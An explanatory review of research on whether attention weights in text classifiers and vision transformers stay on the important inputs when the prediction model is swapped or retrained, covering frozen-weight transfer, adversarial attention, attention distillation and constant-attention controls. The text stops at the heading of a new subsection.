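# Whether attention weights stay on the important inputs when the prediction model changes

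## Attention weights, the prediction model and the claim in dispute

Attention is a component of neural networks that gives each part of an input a weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. They set how much each part contributes to a weighted sum, which the rest of the network uses in place of the full input. Colouring the words of a text by their weights produces an attention map. Researchers have often presented such maps as showing what a model relied on for its answer.

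Training shapes the attention weights and the rest of the system together. The prediction model (many papers say "downstream model") is the part that takes the weighted input and produces the output. If a developer replaces the prediction model, or retrains it from a different random start, the attention weights may stay on the inputs that matter for the task or shift to others. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which happens. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because researchers test different claims and describe them in the same words.

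### How a text classifier uses attention

The classifiers in the dispute share a general design, which Jain and Wallace (2019) describe in *Attention is not Explanation*. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An encoder turns the embeddings into a second list of numbers per token, the hidden state hᵢ, where i is the token's position. In most of the early experiments the encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once forwards and once backwards and joins the results. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a version with embeddings of 200 numbers and hidden states of 400, half from each direction.

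A small scoring function then reduces each hidden state to a single score eᵢ. One common form is

eᵢ = q · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

where W, b and q are learned and stay the same for every text. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

aᵢ = softmax(e)ᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. Three tokens with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, for instance, get weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network next multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results:

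c = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

The sum c has the same length as one hidden state, however long the text is. An output layer computes ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ holds learned parameters and σ turns the result into a probability for each label. In this simple design, the output layer is the entire prediction model. Other designs add networks between the attention layer and the output.

Training adjusts the encoder, the scoring function and the output layer together to reduce the same error. The scoring function therefore learns to produce weights that the output layer can use, while the output layer adapts to those weights. That is the reason for asking what happens when one of them changes.

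An attention map shows the weights next to words, but the model applies them to hidden states. A BiLSTM's hidden state at any position depends on the words to either side, so a large weight on "a" in "what a waste of time" may pass on information about "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused much of the trouble they found, and the weights agreed far better with other measures of importance when the encoder handled each word separately.

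Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, repeat the attention operation in many layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that compute their own weights for every position in the text. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, or 672 sets of weights for each position, according to Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. The prediction model is also harder to identify, because the output of one attention layer goes mostly to more layers that contain attention. "The attention weights" of a language model therefore means the weights from a chosen layer and head, or an average.

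Dangal and Shakya average attention weights over all layers and heads, and one of their measurements shows how this can mislead. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the mean weight on the token 100 places back was about 3.7 times the weight on the token five places back. The cause was an attention sink, a position (often the first token) that receives a large weight without carrying task information. In their sampling scheme, the position 100 places back coincided with the start of the text, and they excluded that distance from the analysis. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, noted that few studies had examined attention as explanation with multiple heads, so applying results from single-layer classifiers to language models requires caution.

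### The exchange of 2019

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should give a different output. They reported that neither held consistently for BiLSTM models. In their example, a negative film review, the trained weights emphasise "waste". They then computed a second set of weights to differ as much as possible from the first. This set emphasises "was", but the classifier's output is 0.01 with either set, so the two sets suggest different explanations for the same prediction.

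In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this proves less than it seems to, because Jain and Wallace altered a trained model's weights one text at a time and did not train a model that would produce the altered weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the original one false. They also took weights from a trained BiLSTM classifier and imposed them on a simpler network that handled each word in isolation. The simpler network scored higher with these weights than with weights it learned itself. They concluded that the weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent".

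That conclusion is worded more strongly than the experiment supports. A second network made good use of the first one's weights, but "not model-dependent" can suggest that any model would have arrived at them. Later papers did little to clarify this. Bibal and colleagues found that contributors often based their claims on one or two tasks of their own choosing, with different embeddings and different architectures around the attention layer. Under those conditions, two results can seem to contradict each other when they are answers to different questions.

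"Explanation" has two senses in this exchange. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by whether someone who has the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs better than someone who lacks it. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It can be plausible under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) even if it is unfaithful or the model's answer is wrong.

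Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a case in which confusing plausibility with faithfulness does harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, its plausibility makes the harm worse. Jain and Wallace were testing for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that Jain and Wallace's findings should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a prediction, but did not think they threatened work that aims for plausible rationales. Attention weights that carry over to another network could be plausible, faithful or neither, and the experiments are needed before arguing which.

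### Three claims under one phrase

"The weights do not depend on the model" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

The claim can mean that frozen weights help a new network. Frozen weights are attention weights that one trained model has computed and an experimenter imposes unchanged on another. The new network learns the task with those weights in place. The experimenter then compares its score with those of the same network learning its own weights and a uniform baseline, the same network with equal weight on every position. A higher score than both shows that the frozen weights contain something the new network can use and would not have learned on its own. It doesn't show where the new network would have put its weights if it had learned them itself.

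A stronger reading of the claim is that attention gives high weight to the same inputs when it is retrained. To test this, an experimenter trains attention again with a different encoder, a different prediction model or only a different random seed, then compares the two sets of weights text by text. The task score is of little use here, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still weight nearly every word differently. The comparison also requires an estimate of how much the weights normally vary, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their main classifier from several random seeds before judging how unusual any alternative weights were.

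The remaining reading concerns selection transfer. The experimenter keeps only the words that one model attends to most and gives them, without their attention weights, to a second model. If the second model still gets the answers right, and does better than it would with the same number of randomly chosen words, the selection is sufficient for it. This test does not show whether the second model would have made the same selection or how important the discarded words are.

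Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even in ordinary cases. Suppose a review calls a film "dreadful" and, some lines later, "a waste of time". Either remark is enough to predict the label. One classifier puts most of its attention weight on "dreadful", and another, trained from a different seed, puts most of it on "waste". The first classifier's weights would help a new network if they were frozen and used there, and a second model could predict the label from "dreadful" alone, but the relearned weights favor a different word.

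Wiegreffe and Pinter found something similar in real hospital discharge summaries labelled for diabetes. Frozen attention weights helped the simpler network, even though the weights on summaries without the diagnosis varied rather arbitrarily between random seeds. The comparison with the invented review is loose, because the review has two informative words and a summary without the diagnosis may have none. Still, the result shows that attention weights can be useful without being reproducible.

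Agreement between models can be just as misleading. Two classifiers might both place their largest weight on the final full stop. The relearned attention would then closely match the original, but a second model that received only the full stop would have no information about the review. This is plausible, since *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding that BERT, a widely used transformer, places a surprisingly large share of its attention on commas, full stops and separator markers.

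Bai and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which frozen weights would succeed for the wrong reason. In this case, a classifier would learn to highlight the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, regardless of what those words are. The prediction model could then infer the label from which end of the text has the weight. They call this a combinatorial shortcut, meaning that the pattern of weights itself gives the prediction model the answer. A new network that can tell positions apart would score well with those weights frozen. But a second model given only the highlighted words, without their positions, would receive words like "The" or "again", which have no bearing on the label. A model can therefore score well with frozen weights even if those weights never fall on an important word.

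### Deciding which inputs are important

Every version of the claim refers to key features, which are the parts of an input that carry information about the correct output. Researchers have three ways to identify these parts, and each has problems.

The cleanest way to know which inputs are important is to plant them. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned each a positive or negative label at random, and then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else in the text is related to the label, so a classifier with high accuracy must be using the articles. The random labels are essential because, with the original labels, the classifier could have relied on the opinions and ignored the articles. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier image dataset, whose builders had paired dogs and birds with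 fixed backgrounds and assumed that a model would have to use the background. A model trained on those images could score highly from the animal alone.

An experimenter can also add features that are certain not to matter. Bai and colleagues did this by adding the same four meaningless tokens to every text. Any weight on those tokens reduces the weight left for the key features.

Planting features makes the test less realistic. The attention of a classifier that can use only "a" and "the" may behave differently from that of a classifier that can use a full vocabulary of praise and complaint. Planted features also have to be local and easy to list, which excludes irony or a change of mind in the last paragraph.

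Human annotators can mark the important inputs in natural text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, known as rationales. Agreement between annotators was substantial where it was measured. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from about 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for checking factual claims. But the marked passages are meant to be sufficient for the answer and do not always include all the evidence, so a model that attends to unmarked evidence will wrongly appear to be attending to unimportant inputs.

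Which words count as key also depends partly on the instructions given to annotators. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) finds that the datasets in ERASER were created by different procedures. In a set of common-sense questions, annotators highlighted words in the question that justify the correct answer. In a set of sentence pairs, DeYoung and colleagues report, annotators had to mark words in both sentences if the two contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second if the pair was neutral. A deeper problem is that a model can be right for reasons no annotator would think of, such as a grammatical pattern that happens to correlate with one label. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that comparison with human judgement measures plausibility and should have no part in evaluating faithfulness.

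The third method removes words and watches the output. DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the drop in the probability of the predicted label when the chosen words are deleted:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

where m(x)ⱼ is the probability that model m gives to label j for text x, and r is the set of chosen words. A large drop means the words had influence. A companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the chosen words and checks whether they still lead to the same prediction. Removal remains in everyday use: *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention over the sentences of a legal case by deleting the most-attended sentences and checking how the predictions change.

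This removal test fails when evidence is redundant. If either of two words is enough for the label, deleting one changes nothing, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, whichever word the experimenter deletes first is then classed as useless. Retraining the model after each deletion does not solve the problem, because the new model may reach the old accuracy from the other word. The test also always runs on a particular model, so the key features it finds may be key only for that model. Using them to judge whether attention is independent of the model is nearly circular.

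### What the experiments measure

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the usual measure of distance between two sets of weights on the same text. With m now standing for the position-by-position average of weight sets a and b,

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / mᵢ)

Identical sets of attention weights have a JSD of 0. Sets that have no weight on any common position have the maximum JSD of ln 2, or about 0.693, regardless of input length. The formula treats all positions alike, whether or not they matter to the task.

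Top-k overlap counts how many of the k most heavily weighted inputs two models share. It ignores the many tiny weights, which is an advantage in long documents. Jain and Wallace, who had compared full rankings of words, admitted that irrelevant words might have added noise and that agreement could still be strong at the top of the list. They also said that k would be hard to choose. The overlap misses important words if k is too small and includes unimportant ones if k is too large.

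Total weight on key features, the simplest of the measures, is the sum of the attention weights on the inputs known to be key. It means little without the share of the text that those inputs make up. In the beer reviews with planted articles, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to over 97% accuracy and found 8.6% of its attention weight on the articles, which were 7.9% of the words. The classifier depended entirely on the articles but gave them barely more weight than an even spread would have. Zhou and colleagues take this as strong evidence against reading attention as attribution, at least on their modified data. A milder interpretation is possible because the BiLSTM mixes information between words. Information about an article may already have spread to its neighbours' hidden states, and the classifier may have used it through the weights on those neighbours, although a reader of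 the attention map would still not have found the articles.

Zhou and colleagues found that attention can change considerably when the same model is retrained. In one variant of their data, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and these made up 4.1% of the words. Over 11 training runs with the same task, data distribution and architecture, these articles received 15.9% of the attention weight on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One run put all the attention on them, but this did not persist when they trained the model again. Accuracy stayed above 97% in every run.

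Task score is the prediction model's accuracy or F1 (F1 combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds). Tests of frozen weights and of selection transfer depend on it. A high score is informative only when compared with the uniform baseline, because on some datasets equal weights do almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news datasets from their study for this reason, arguing that attention is not an explanation when the task doesn't need it.

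A three-token text shows how far these measures can diverge. Tokens 1 and 2 are key, token 3 is filler, and the original model gives the three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares this model with two others.

| Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 | JSD from the original | Most-attended token | Total weight on key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (original) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.147 | 2 | 0.9 |
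| 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.064 | 1 | 0.6 |

For the weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the average with the original is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Each half of the JSD formula is then ½ × (0.7 ln(0.7/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)), or about 0.074, and token 3 adds nothing. The JSD is 0.147 and the most-attended token has changed, so the attention has moved by either measure. However, weight moved only between the key tokens, and their total is still 0.9.

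With weights of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the JSD is less than half as large and the most-attended token is the same. A study that relied on those two measures would report fairly stable attention, although a third of the weight on key tokens has gone to the filler. JSD alone can show that the weights changed, but not that they moved away from the key features.

The total depends on who chose the key features. If an annotator had judged token 1 sufficient and marked no others, the swap between tokens 1 and 2 would have cut the weight on key features from 0.7 to 0.2, and the same two models would have been evidence that attention does not stay on the important inputs.

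## Attention weights frozen and given to a different network

Wiegreffe and Pinter based the phrase "not model-dependent" on their test of frozen weights. Arbitrary weights should not help the simpler network in that test, so if the network improves, the weights must contain some information about the texts or their labels.

### The token-level diagnostic

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained an ordinary classifier with a BiLSTM encoder (an LSTM for short) and kept the weights it gave to each text. They then replaced the LSTM and the attention layer with a hidden layer that handles one token at a time:

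uᵢ = tanh(V xᵢ + d)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i. No other token appears in the formula, so "good" produces the same vector in "a good film" and "not a good film". The weighted sum uses the stored weights aᵢ instead of learned ones. Training adjusts V, d and the output layer but does not change the stored weights. At test time, the network again receives the weights that the LSTM classifier computed for each text.

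Wiegreffe and Pinter used four English datasets. Two of them, Diabetes and Anemia, consist of discharge summaries from intensive care. The task in Diabetes is to predict whether the patient has been diagnosed with diabetes, and in Anemia whether the patient's anemia is chronic or acute. The summaries average about 1,900 tokens in Diabetes and 2,200 in Anemia. The other two datasets, SST and IMDb, are used to classify text as positive or negative. SST contains single sentences averaging 19 tokens, and IMDb contains film reviews averaging 179. The table gives F1 on the positive class.

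| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Token-level | uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Token-level | its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Token-level | the LSTM's, frozen | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

On every dataset, the token-level network did best with the LSTM's frozen attention weights, second best with weights it learned itself, and worst with uniform weights. With the frozen weights, it also beat the LSTM that had uniform weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter infer from this that the attention layer matters more than the choice of encoder on these datasets. On IMDb, the network with frozen weights scored slightly higher than the full LSTM classifier (0.905 versus 0.902).

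The frozen weights helped much more on Diabetes than on SST. Uniform weighting gives each token in an average Diabetes summary about 0.05% of the weight, so a few words that mention the disease barely affect the sum. The frozen weights raised F1 there from 0.404 to 0.753. In a 19-token SST sentence, each word already gets about 5% under uniform weighting, so there is less to gain. The frozen weights scored 0.012 higher than uniform weights and 0.007 higher than the network's own weights. SST has 1,725 test sentences, so a gain of 0.007 is roughly a dozen sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter report one score per condition without the spread across random seeds, so a gain that small could be noise.

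The uniform LSTM row comes from a comparison that Wiegreffe and Pinter ran first, on six datasets, to find out where attention improved the scores. On AgNews, which separates world news from business news, learned weights scored 0.964 and uniform weights 0.960. On 20News, which separates hockey from baseball, the scores were 0.942 and 0.934. They dropped both datasets because the gaps were so narrow. They kept SST as borderline, although its gap of 0.009 is hardly wider than the 0.008 on 20News. They later defended this choice on the grounds that SST weights changed little between random seeds.

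### A trained adversary

The diagnostic leaves open whether any weights that suit an LSTM would suit the token-level network too. To find out, Wiegreffe and Pinter needed weights that were very different from the original ones but still worked for an LSTM. Jain and Wallace had found such weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained an adversary, a second LSTM classifier whose single set of parameters had to produce the unusual weights for every text. Its loss on each text is

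L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(a′ ∥ a)

where ŷ and a are the original classifier's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ′ and a′ are the adversary's. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted label probabilities. With two labels it is simply the difference in the probability of "positive". The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(a′ ∥ a) = Σᵢ a′ᵢ ln(a′ᵢ / aᵢ)

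The divergence term grows as the adversary puts weight where the original classifier put little. The loss subtracts this term, so training pushes the attention weights apart while keeping the predictions close, and λ sets how much the predictions can differ in exchange for greater divergence. The loss does not include the true labels, so any accuracy the adversary has comes from imitating the original classifier.

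The next table shows the adversary at λ = 0.001, the setting Wiegreffe and Pinter used for the diagnostic. The last row, calculated from their test-set counts, is the F1 of a rule that labels every text positive.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD between adversary's and original weights | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Adversary's own F1 | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
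| Token-level network with adversary's weights, F1 | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| "Positive" for every text, F1 | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

The clearest case is IMDb, where the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original classifier, though its weights had little in common with the original ones. With the adversary's weights, the token-level network reached an F1 of 0.700, far below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights and barely above the score from always predicting "positive". On SST, the network's score with the adversary's weights was lower than the score from always predicting "positive".

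The likely explanation is that an LSTM encoder spreads information between positions. An adversarial model trained to put its attention weights elsewhere can learn to read a whole review at a full stop, but a token-level network that gives the same full stop a large weight receives only the full stop. Weights that work well in one model can therefore be useless in another. The weights that transferred in the first table came from classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained in the ordinary way, and using attention does not guarantee that weights will transfer.

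The Diabetes results are more mixed. The adversary's own F1 was 0.690, below the 0.706 of an LSTM with uniform weights, so its attention already worked poorly in its own model. The token-level network still scored higher with the adversary's weights (0.503) than with uniform ones (0.404). Wiegreffe and Pinter describe adversarial weights as "usually completely incapable" of guiding the simpler network, which is too strong for this dataset.

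Anemia is an exception, because the adversary's weights worked as well there as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, in which most records are positive. Positive records in such datasets tend to contain a few telltale words, so it is hard for an adversary to find other positions that support the same prediction. Its weights therefore stayed closer to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere.

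That account is plausible but incomplete. JSD differs by only about 0.04 between Anemia and IMDb, yet one set of weights was fully useful and the other nearly worthless. JSD also cannot show whether weight moved off the telltale words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter do not report the total weight on them. Another of their results does support the general idea. At λ = 0.01, the adversary's weights on Anemia had no measurable overlap with the original, and its own F1 fell to 0.872, below the uniform baseline of 0.899. On IMDb, with almost no overlap, the adversary still scored 0.885, slightly above the uniform baseline. The LSTM seems to have had fewer substitutes for the original positions in the Anemia records than in the film reviews.

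### From one transfer to "not model-dependent"

The diagnostic's own results cast doubt on the claim that the weights measure token importance independently of the model. The token-level network had the same training texts and labels and could have learned any weights, but it performed worse with the weights it learned than with the LSTM's. If importance were in the text for any model to find, the network's own weights should have come closer to matching that performance, at least on Diabetes, where they fell short by 0.054.

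Some of the gain may come from information in the LSTM's weights that the token-level network cannot compute itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the simpler network as having no access to context, which is true of its hidden layer, but the LSTM computed each weight after processing the whole text. If the LSTM gives "good" a small weight after "not", the token-level network benefits from the negation without processing it. In the extreme case, the weights would signal the label itself, and the diagnostic has no control that rules this out.

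The LSTM's attention weights helped a network that receives only the words, although there was reason to expect them to hurt it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), which starts from the same classifier design, suggests that a hidden state may be only loosely tied to the word at its position, because nothing in training requires the two to correspond. The improvement is some evidence that weights from ordinary training fall on useful words, or close to them, more often than the adversary's weights do.

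The experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions. Wiegreffe and Pinter moved weights between only one pair of architectures, and only from the more capable network to the simpler one. Both networks learned the same task from the same labelled texts, so any quirk of a dataset that the LSTM had picked up was equally useful to the simpler network. Every task had two labels, which Wiegreffe and Pinter note leaves a lot of freedom, because a classifier can reduce the 179 tokens of an average IMDb review to a single number in many ways. They left question answering, tasks that produce sequences, and languages other than English to future work.

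### Attention transfer in vision transformers

A later experiment on images removes one of these limits, because the teacher learned a different task from the student. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Attention is the only operation that moves information between patches, so replacing the attention weights changes only how that information is routed.

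The main teacher was a large vision transformer with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. It was trained by masked autoencoding, in which a network reconstructs missing patches of an image. This training uses no class labels, so the teacher's attention was never trained to signal an image's class. The student had the same architecture but started from random parameters, and it was trained to classify images from ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes.

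Li and colleagues transferred attention in two ways. In Attention Copy, a large-scale version of the frozen-weight test, the teacher processes each image and the student uses the teacher's attention weights in every layer and head while learning all its other parameters. Both networks have to run at test time. In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own attention weights, and an extra loss term penalises differences from the teacher's. The student can deviate where that helps with the task, and the teacher is no longer needed after training.

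The student reached 83.0% accuracy when trained from scratch, 85.1% with copied attention and 85.7% with distilled attention. Fine-tuning, which starts from all of the teacher's parameters and continues training on the labels, also reached 85.7%. Copying the attention alone achieved 2.1 of the 2.7 points that fine-tuning gained over training from scratch. Attention from an untrained teacher lowered the student's accuracy to 72.7%, so the benefit depends on what the teacher had learned.

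Results for other teachers are more mixed than the main results. MoCo-v3 and DINO train on images without labels, and FLIP trains on images paired with text.

| Teacher | Student from scratch | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, large | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| FLIP, large | 83.0 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| MoCo-v3, large | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
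| Masked autoencoder, base size | 82.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| DINO, base size | 82.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Untrained, large | 83.0 | 72.7 | 76.3 | n/a |

Students given copied attention from three of the five trained teachers did slightly worse than students given no transfer. The results for MoCo-v3 and DINO do not support Li and colleagues' claim that copying keeps most of the benefit for each pre-training method. Distillation improved on training from scratch in all five cases, which suggests, as Li and colleagues also propose, that the freedom to adjust the weights matters. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 85.6% when they copied attention from a teacher already fine-tuned for classification, so the attention learned for reconstruction was good for classification but not ideal.

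Two networks can share most of their attention and still compute different things from it. The copied weights come to about ten million numbers per image, so the student might have used them to rebuild the teacher. But its internal features were no more similar to those of the fine-tuned teacher than the features of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model also raised accuracy to 86.3%, which would not happen if they made all the same mistakes.

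The advantage of copying attention shrank when the teacher and student were trained on different kinds of images. With a teacher pre-trained on COCO, whose images are quite different from ImageNet's, copying reached 83.1% on ImageNet, while fine-tuning reached 85.2%. On the 2017 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images, a student with attention copied from an ImageNet teacher scored 69.1%, compared with 49.7% for training from scratch and 75.9% for fine-tuning. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) applies the method to a different kind of network, using attention maps from a pre-trained vision transformer to guide the training of a diffusion transformer, which generates images.

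#### When the architectures differ

Li and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, or nearly the same. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teachers whose architectures differed from the student's in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. They took 20 pre-trained teachers from 11 families and transferred their attention to one standard student. Attention from seven families helped, but attention from the other four (DINOv2, a variant of it with extra tokens, CLIP and BEiTv2) left the student up to 5.1 points worse than training from scratch. The split was the same across three random seeds and different model sizes. The researchers retested two of the four failing families with 100 epochs of training instead of 20, and both still failed.

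Qin and colleagues trace the failures to small architectural parts that the standard student lacks. DINOv2, for example, has learned factors that rescale the output of each block. When the researchers added the missing parts to the student with random starting values, all four failing families began to help. The parts did not raise accuracy by themselves. A DINOv2-style student trained from scratch scored 60.1%, while the standard student scored 63.1%.

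This is the most direct evidence against reading "not model-dependent" broadly, because the same teacher's attention helped or harmed depending on the network that received it. The reason is less certain. With distillation, the standard student matched the teacher's attention closely in the early layers but not in the last three, so the failure was at least partly due to incomplete transfer. Their Attention Copy, as they define it, copies and freezes the parameters that compute attention, whereas Li and colleagues copied the attention weights themselves. The same parameters can produce different attention weights when applied to different features, so a clean test of frozen weights across architectures would have to fix the weights for each image.

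Qin and colleagues also measured how well each teacher's attention located the object in a picture, a close proxy for whether it falls on the key features. This score did not predict whether the attention would help a student. DeiT, whose attention helped the student, scored 51.6%, while DINOv2, whose attention harmed it, scored 69.8%. Adding the missing parts to the BEiTv2 teacher's student turned a loss from transfer into a gain, while the student's own score for locating objects fell from 68.2% to 51.6%. The usefulness of attention weights to a second network therefore seems to be a poor indicator of whether they lie on the object.

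#### The same attention, different accuracy

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) measured how closely distillation copies attention, using a smaller student and 100 of the ImageNet classes. The average KL divergence between teacher and student attention was 0.017 after distillation, compared with 2.15 for a student trained from scratch. A fine-tuned student started with the teacher's parameters but ended at 1.65, so its attention changed a lot when it was free to adapt to classification.

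Ponnock's distilled students stopped training at different times, and their accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 88.0%, but their attention remained almost identical. Attention settled early, while the rest of the network kept improving. The difference in training time also complicates Li and colleagues' finding that distilled students perform worse than fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar kinds of image. Ponnock reproduced this gap, but at this small scale much of it came from stopping training too soon. When the students completed their full training schedule, the gap shrank in two of three runs to below the threshold he had set in advance.

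### Constant attention as a control

Frozen weights can help a network by pointing to what matters in a particular input, or by mixing tokens in a routine way that suits almost any input, such as having each word draw on its neighbours. Only the first concerns the importance of particular words, and a good score does not show which kind of help the weights gave.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested pre-trained language models with attention weights that no longer depended on the input. They ran six models, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, over unlabelled text. For each attention head, they averaged the weights position by position and then used that average for every input, so the head gave the tenth word the same weight whether it was "the" or "dreadful". They kept the rest of the model fixed, trained a small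 classifier on its internal outputs, and compared the result with the same procedure on the unaltered model.

Replacing all the attention weights lowered the score by 8% on average over six tasks, and never by more than 20%. Replacing half of them made little difference in almost every case and occasionally raised the score. The table shows four of the tasks for the base version of RoBERTa and adds a condition in which Hassid and colleagues set all attention weights to zero.

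| Attention weights | Sentiment | Whether one sentence follows from another | Finding names | Judging grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each input | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Constant average | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Zero | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

For sentiment, attention raised the score by 0.11 compared with no attention, and 0.07 of that gain remained when the weights could not respond to the text. For finding names, nearly all of the gain remained (0.32 of 0.35), but for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, only 0.03 of 0.12 remained. A good score is therefore much stronger evidence of attention to particular words on some tasks than on others.

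In about 90% of the averaged patterns, each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the special markers that these models add to the text. The patterns are still learned. A hand-made pattern in which weight declines with distance scored 0.79 on sentiment, no better than zero attention, while averages from a different dataset worked as well as averages from the task's own texts. Hassid and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what constant attention can do, since a better constant might exist. They also found that the models with the best original scores lost the most with constant attention, so stronger models seem to make more use of attention that responds to the input.

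In the vision experiments, an untrained teacher supplies neither routine attention patterns nor a sensible response to the image, so the drop to 72.7% does not show which of these the student was missing. A more informative control would give the student the trained teacher's average attention for each head, using the same weights for every image. If accuracy stayed near 85%, the benefit of the transferred weights would depend little on the content of particular images.

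*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, September 2026) later extended constant attention to language models that generate text. Halfway through pre-training, it replaced the quarter of heads whose weights varied least between texts with fixed patterns fitted to their averages. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Choosing heads at random from the same layers nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model, so some heads' weights depend on the text much more than others'. An attention map from a head whose weights depend little on the text would mostly show position.

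*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) concludes from earlier studies of this kind that much of attention's dependence on the input is unnecessary for task performance. That conclusion depends heavily on the task. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose attention weights were set randomly and never changed. On Yelp reviews labelled for sentiment, such a model scored 92.56% and a standard transformer 90.55%. On a retrieval task, in which the model reads a list of paired symbols and must give the partner of one of them, it scored 11.24% and the standard transformer 100%.

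Retrieval requires the model to find one particular item, and no fixed attention pattern can find it in every list. Sentiment is usually spread over many words, so a model can recover it from almost any weighted mix of them. Two of the four datasets in Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic, SST and IMdb, are sentiment tasks. Their Diabetes dataset is closer to retrieval, because each summary has a few telling words among nearly 2,000. The LSTM's frozen weights also helped the simpler network most on this dataset.

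## Attention learned again alongside a different prediction model

In the frozen-weight tests, the experimenter fixed the attention weights and the network adapted to them. When a network learns its own attention weights, training adjusts each attention score according to how the output layer responds to the hidden state at that position. Two different output layers can therefore lead to different attention weights on the same text.

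### How the output layer moves the attention scores

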